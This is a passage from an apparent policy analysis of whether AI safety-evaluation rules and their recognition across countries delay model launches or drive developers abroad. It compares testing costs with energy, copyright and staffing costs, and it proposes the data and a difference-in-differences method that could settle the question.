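| Claude 3 Opus web app, 2024 | EU | Unclear | Arrived after 71 days |
| Llama 3.2 image models, 2024 | EU residents and companies | Unpredictable regulation, with a privacy dispute in the background | Excluded by the licence |
| Sora, 2024 | EU and UK | Strict laws | Arrived in under three months |
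| Siri AI on iPhones, 2026 | EU | Competition law | Still missing in early November |
| Siri AI, 2026 | China | Unspecified regulatory requirements | Missing at launch |
| dots, 2026 | EU, UK and Switzerland | Unclear | Arrived after about two months |
| Muse, 2026 | Europe | Unclear | Still missing in early December |

Even if the Commission had accepted every American safety test, Apple would still have had to settle its dispute over rival assistants, and Google to satisfy the Irish regulator. Recognition might have helped with dots or Muse, but only if unfinished European safety assessments were delaying them.

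### Threats to leave, and what followed

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days, he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. Abiri cites the warning as an example of how companies argue against regulation.

OpenAI has since expanded in Europe. In October 2026, two months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, it announced 200 more jobs and an applied AI laboratory in Dublin (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*). That brought its planned hiring in Ireland to 450. The jobs show that the AI Act has not kept OpenAI from hiring in the EU, but they are weak evidence about where it does its most advanced research, because an applied laboratory may mainly help customers use existing models.

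A similar argument arose in California in 2024 over Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and to test for it. In August, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that the bill would cover any company doing business in California, so moving would not avoid it. The governor vetoed the bill in September, so neither claim was tested. Senate Bill 53, which California passed a year later, requires much less, so a developer that stays under it might still have left under Senate Bill 1047.

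These two episodes cannot show how often companies move. A founder who incorporates in London instead of Berlin does not announce the choice, and a developer can send its testing to another country without telling anyone outside the company. The GovAI data would not reveal such moves either, because they record only where and when companies released their models.

Surveys can reach smaller companies, but they record intentions. In December 2022, the German initiative appliedAI published a survey of 113 European AI start-ups, 16% of which said they were considering either giving up AI development or relocating outside the EU. The question combined the two options, so the result doesn't show how many were considering relocation. The start-ups were also responding to a draft of the AI Act, before the EU added most of the duties for general-purpose models and postponed those for high-risk systems.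 Finding out how many left would require tracing the same 113 companies.

In a later survey, nearly 60% of small European technology companies said that regulation had delayed their product development, compared with 44% of small American ones, according to Jones (2025), in *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*. Since many American companies also reported delays, European rules may account for only part of the European figure. The survey came from The App Association, an American trade group that has received more than half of its funding from Apple, which is fighting the EU's rules.

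In July 2025, the heads of 44 European companies, including the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. They said its unclear and overlapping rules would discourage investment, according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025). A week later, Mistral said it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. A company can sincerely dislike a rule and still find it cheaper to comply than to leave. It also has an incentive to exaggerate the burden while lawmakers might still change the rule.

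### Power, copyright and staff

Companies also choose locations for reasons unrelated to safety tests, and these often involve much larger sums. In July 2026, Australia's prime minister announced that owners of large data centres would have to pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, underwrite new power supply and feed in at least as much energy as they use, according to Mondaq.

A data centre that draws 500 megawatts all year would need wind turbines with a total capacity of about 1,430 megawatts, if they ran at 35% of capacity on average. At an assumed construction cost of $1.5 million per megawatt, the turbines would cost about $2.1 billion. That equals about 67 years of testing in the earlier example, where a developer spent $32 million a year on four tests. The comparison exaggerates the burden, because the developer could use or sell the electricity, and underwriting a wind farm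 may only mean promising to buy its output. But even a loss of 5% of the $2.1 billion would exceed three years of testing costs.

Power conditions can deter a developer or, if power is cheap, attract one just as easily. OpenAI's *The next chapter for AI in the EU* mentions infrastructure projects in Germany and Norway. When OpenAI announced the Norwegian project in 2025, it cited the country's hydropower and its cool climate, which reduces the cost of cooling computers. Norway is outside the EU but adopts many EU rules as a member of the European Economic Area, so OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen it to escape European regulation.

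Copyright law may affect training more directly than safety rules do. Australia's government has ruled out an exception that would let developers copy books, music and news for training without permission. According to Mondaq, the EU has such an exception, although authors can opt out, and the UK has proposed one. A country's copyright law generally covers copying within its territory, so a developer could train in a more permissive country and sell the model in Australia. The prime minister wants to keep Australia from becoming a mere warehouse for foreign AI products, but the lack of an exception gives developers a reason to train elsewhere, whatever Australia decides about foreign safety tests.

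Staff can also cost more than tests. If each of OpenAI's 450 planned jobs in Ireland cost $200,000 a year, together they would cost $90 million a year, almost three times as much as the four tests. Stan reports that OpenAI is hiring in Dublin while other technology companies there are cutting jobs. OpenAI may therefore find experienced people more easily than in a city where every employer is recruiting. Easier hiring would probably matter more to the company than a recognition rule that saved it one test a year.

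### What compliance costs

*Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, published in May 2026 by ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, argues that foreign rules divert American companies from developing AI. It reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours, a year's work for 355 people, complying with an EU law.

That law was the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which does not require safety evaluations of AI models. ITIF describes the work as paperwork, but the DMA also requires product changes, such as letting other messaging services connect to WhatsApp, so some of the engineers were probably writing software.

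If a safety evaluation occupied ten people for two months, it would take roughly 2,800 hours at ITIF's rate of about 1,660 hours a year per person. A developer that released four models a year and repeated the evaluation of each in twenty countries would spend about 220,000 hours a year, which is well under half of Meta's DMA figure but still a heavy burden. If regulators accepted one evaluation of each model, the developer would spend about 11,000 hours. The DMA figure doesn't show how many hours a real evaluation takes, which a regulator would need to know.

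ITIF also reports that American companies have paid 83% of all fines under the EU's data protection law. But fines are for breaking the law, so they do not measure the cost of following it. ITIF also warns of AI Act fines of up to 7% of global revenue, although the maximum for providers of general-purpose models is 3%. Its complaint that Europe's competition law covers few Chinese services does not apply to Article 55 of the AI Act, which binds both Chinese and American developers.

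The App Association estimates that European and British technology firms each lose an average of €94,000 to €322,000 a year because AI models and product launches arrive late. It also reports that six in ten have had to wait for access to frontier models. This is consistent with GovAI's finding that only 11% of models were late or missing in the EU, because a single late model can affect thousands of firms. But the loss estimate covers delays of every kind, so it does not show how much repeated safety tests contributed.

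The available prices for safety tests cover only part of the work. The $168 price of a run on the British institute's simulated network, for example, excludes the testers' salaries and the cost of building the network. The $8 million figure for a test in the earlier examples is still an assumption.

### Data that would settle the question

To find out whether evaluation rules delay releases, researchers would need the date each model became available in each country, with separate dates for the web app, the API and major features. They would also need to know when the developer began and finished each required test, and what else was unfinished at the time. If a company completed its European tests in March and released the model there in June, something other than testing probably caused most of the delay.

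A recognition decision would make a useful experiment if it covered some models and not others. If the EU recognised foreign evaluations under Article 55, for example, researchers could compare models above and below the AI Act's computing threshold. The effect of recognition on the average delay would be

(A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

A₁ and A₂ are the average delays for models above the threshold before and after the decision, and B₁ and B₂ are those for models below it. In an invented example, the average delay falls from 40 days to 15 for the large models and from 20 to 10 for the small ones. The delay for large models fell by 25 days, but the delay for small models fell by 10 without needing recognition, so the decision probably saved about 15 days.

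This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same number of days. A new privacy rule that mainly affected large models would distort the result, and so would developers keeping their models just below the threshold to avoid the tests.

Tracking moves requires different records, in which developers report where the testers for each test worked, who employed them and where the computers were, starting at least a year before the recognition decision. Researchers could then compare developers that sell in the host country with those that do not. If both groups move their testing to Singapore at the same rate after the host recognises Singapore's laboratories, recognition is probably not the reason, because a developer without customers in the host country gains nothing from it.

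The EU's AI Office could collect much of this information, since companies that have signed the code of practice already send it reports on their models. It could publish the dates and locations a year later, when they would be less useful to competitors and thieves. Evaluation costs would be harder to obtain, because developers consider them commercial secrets, but the office could publish an average across companies without revealing what any one paid.
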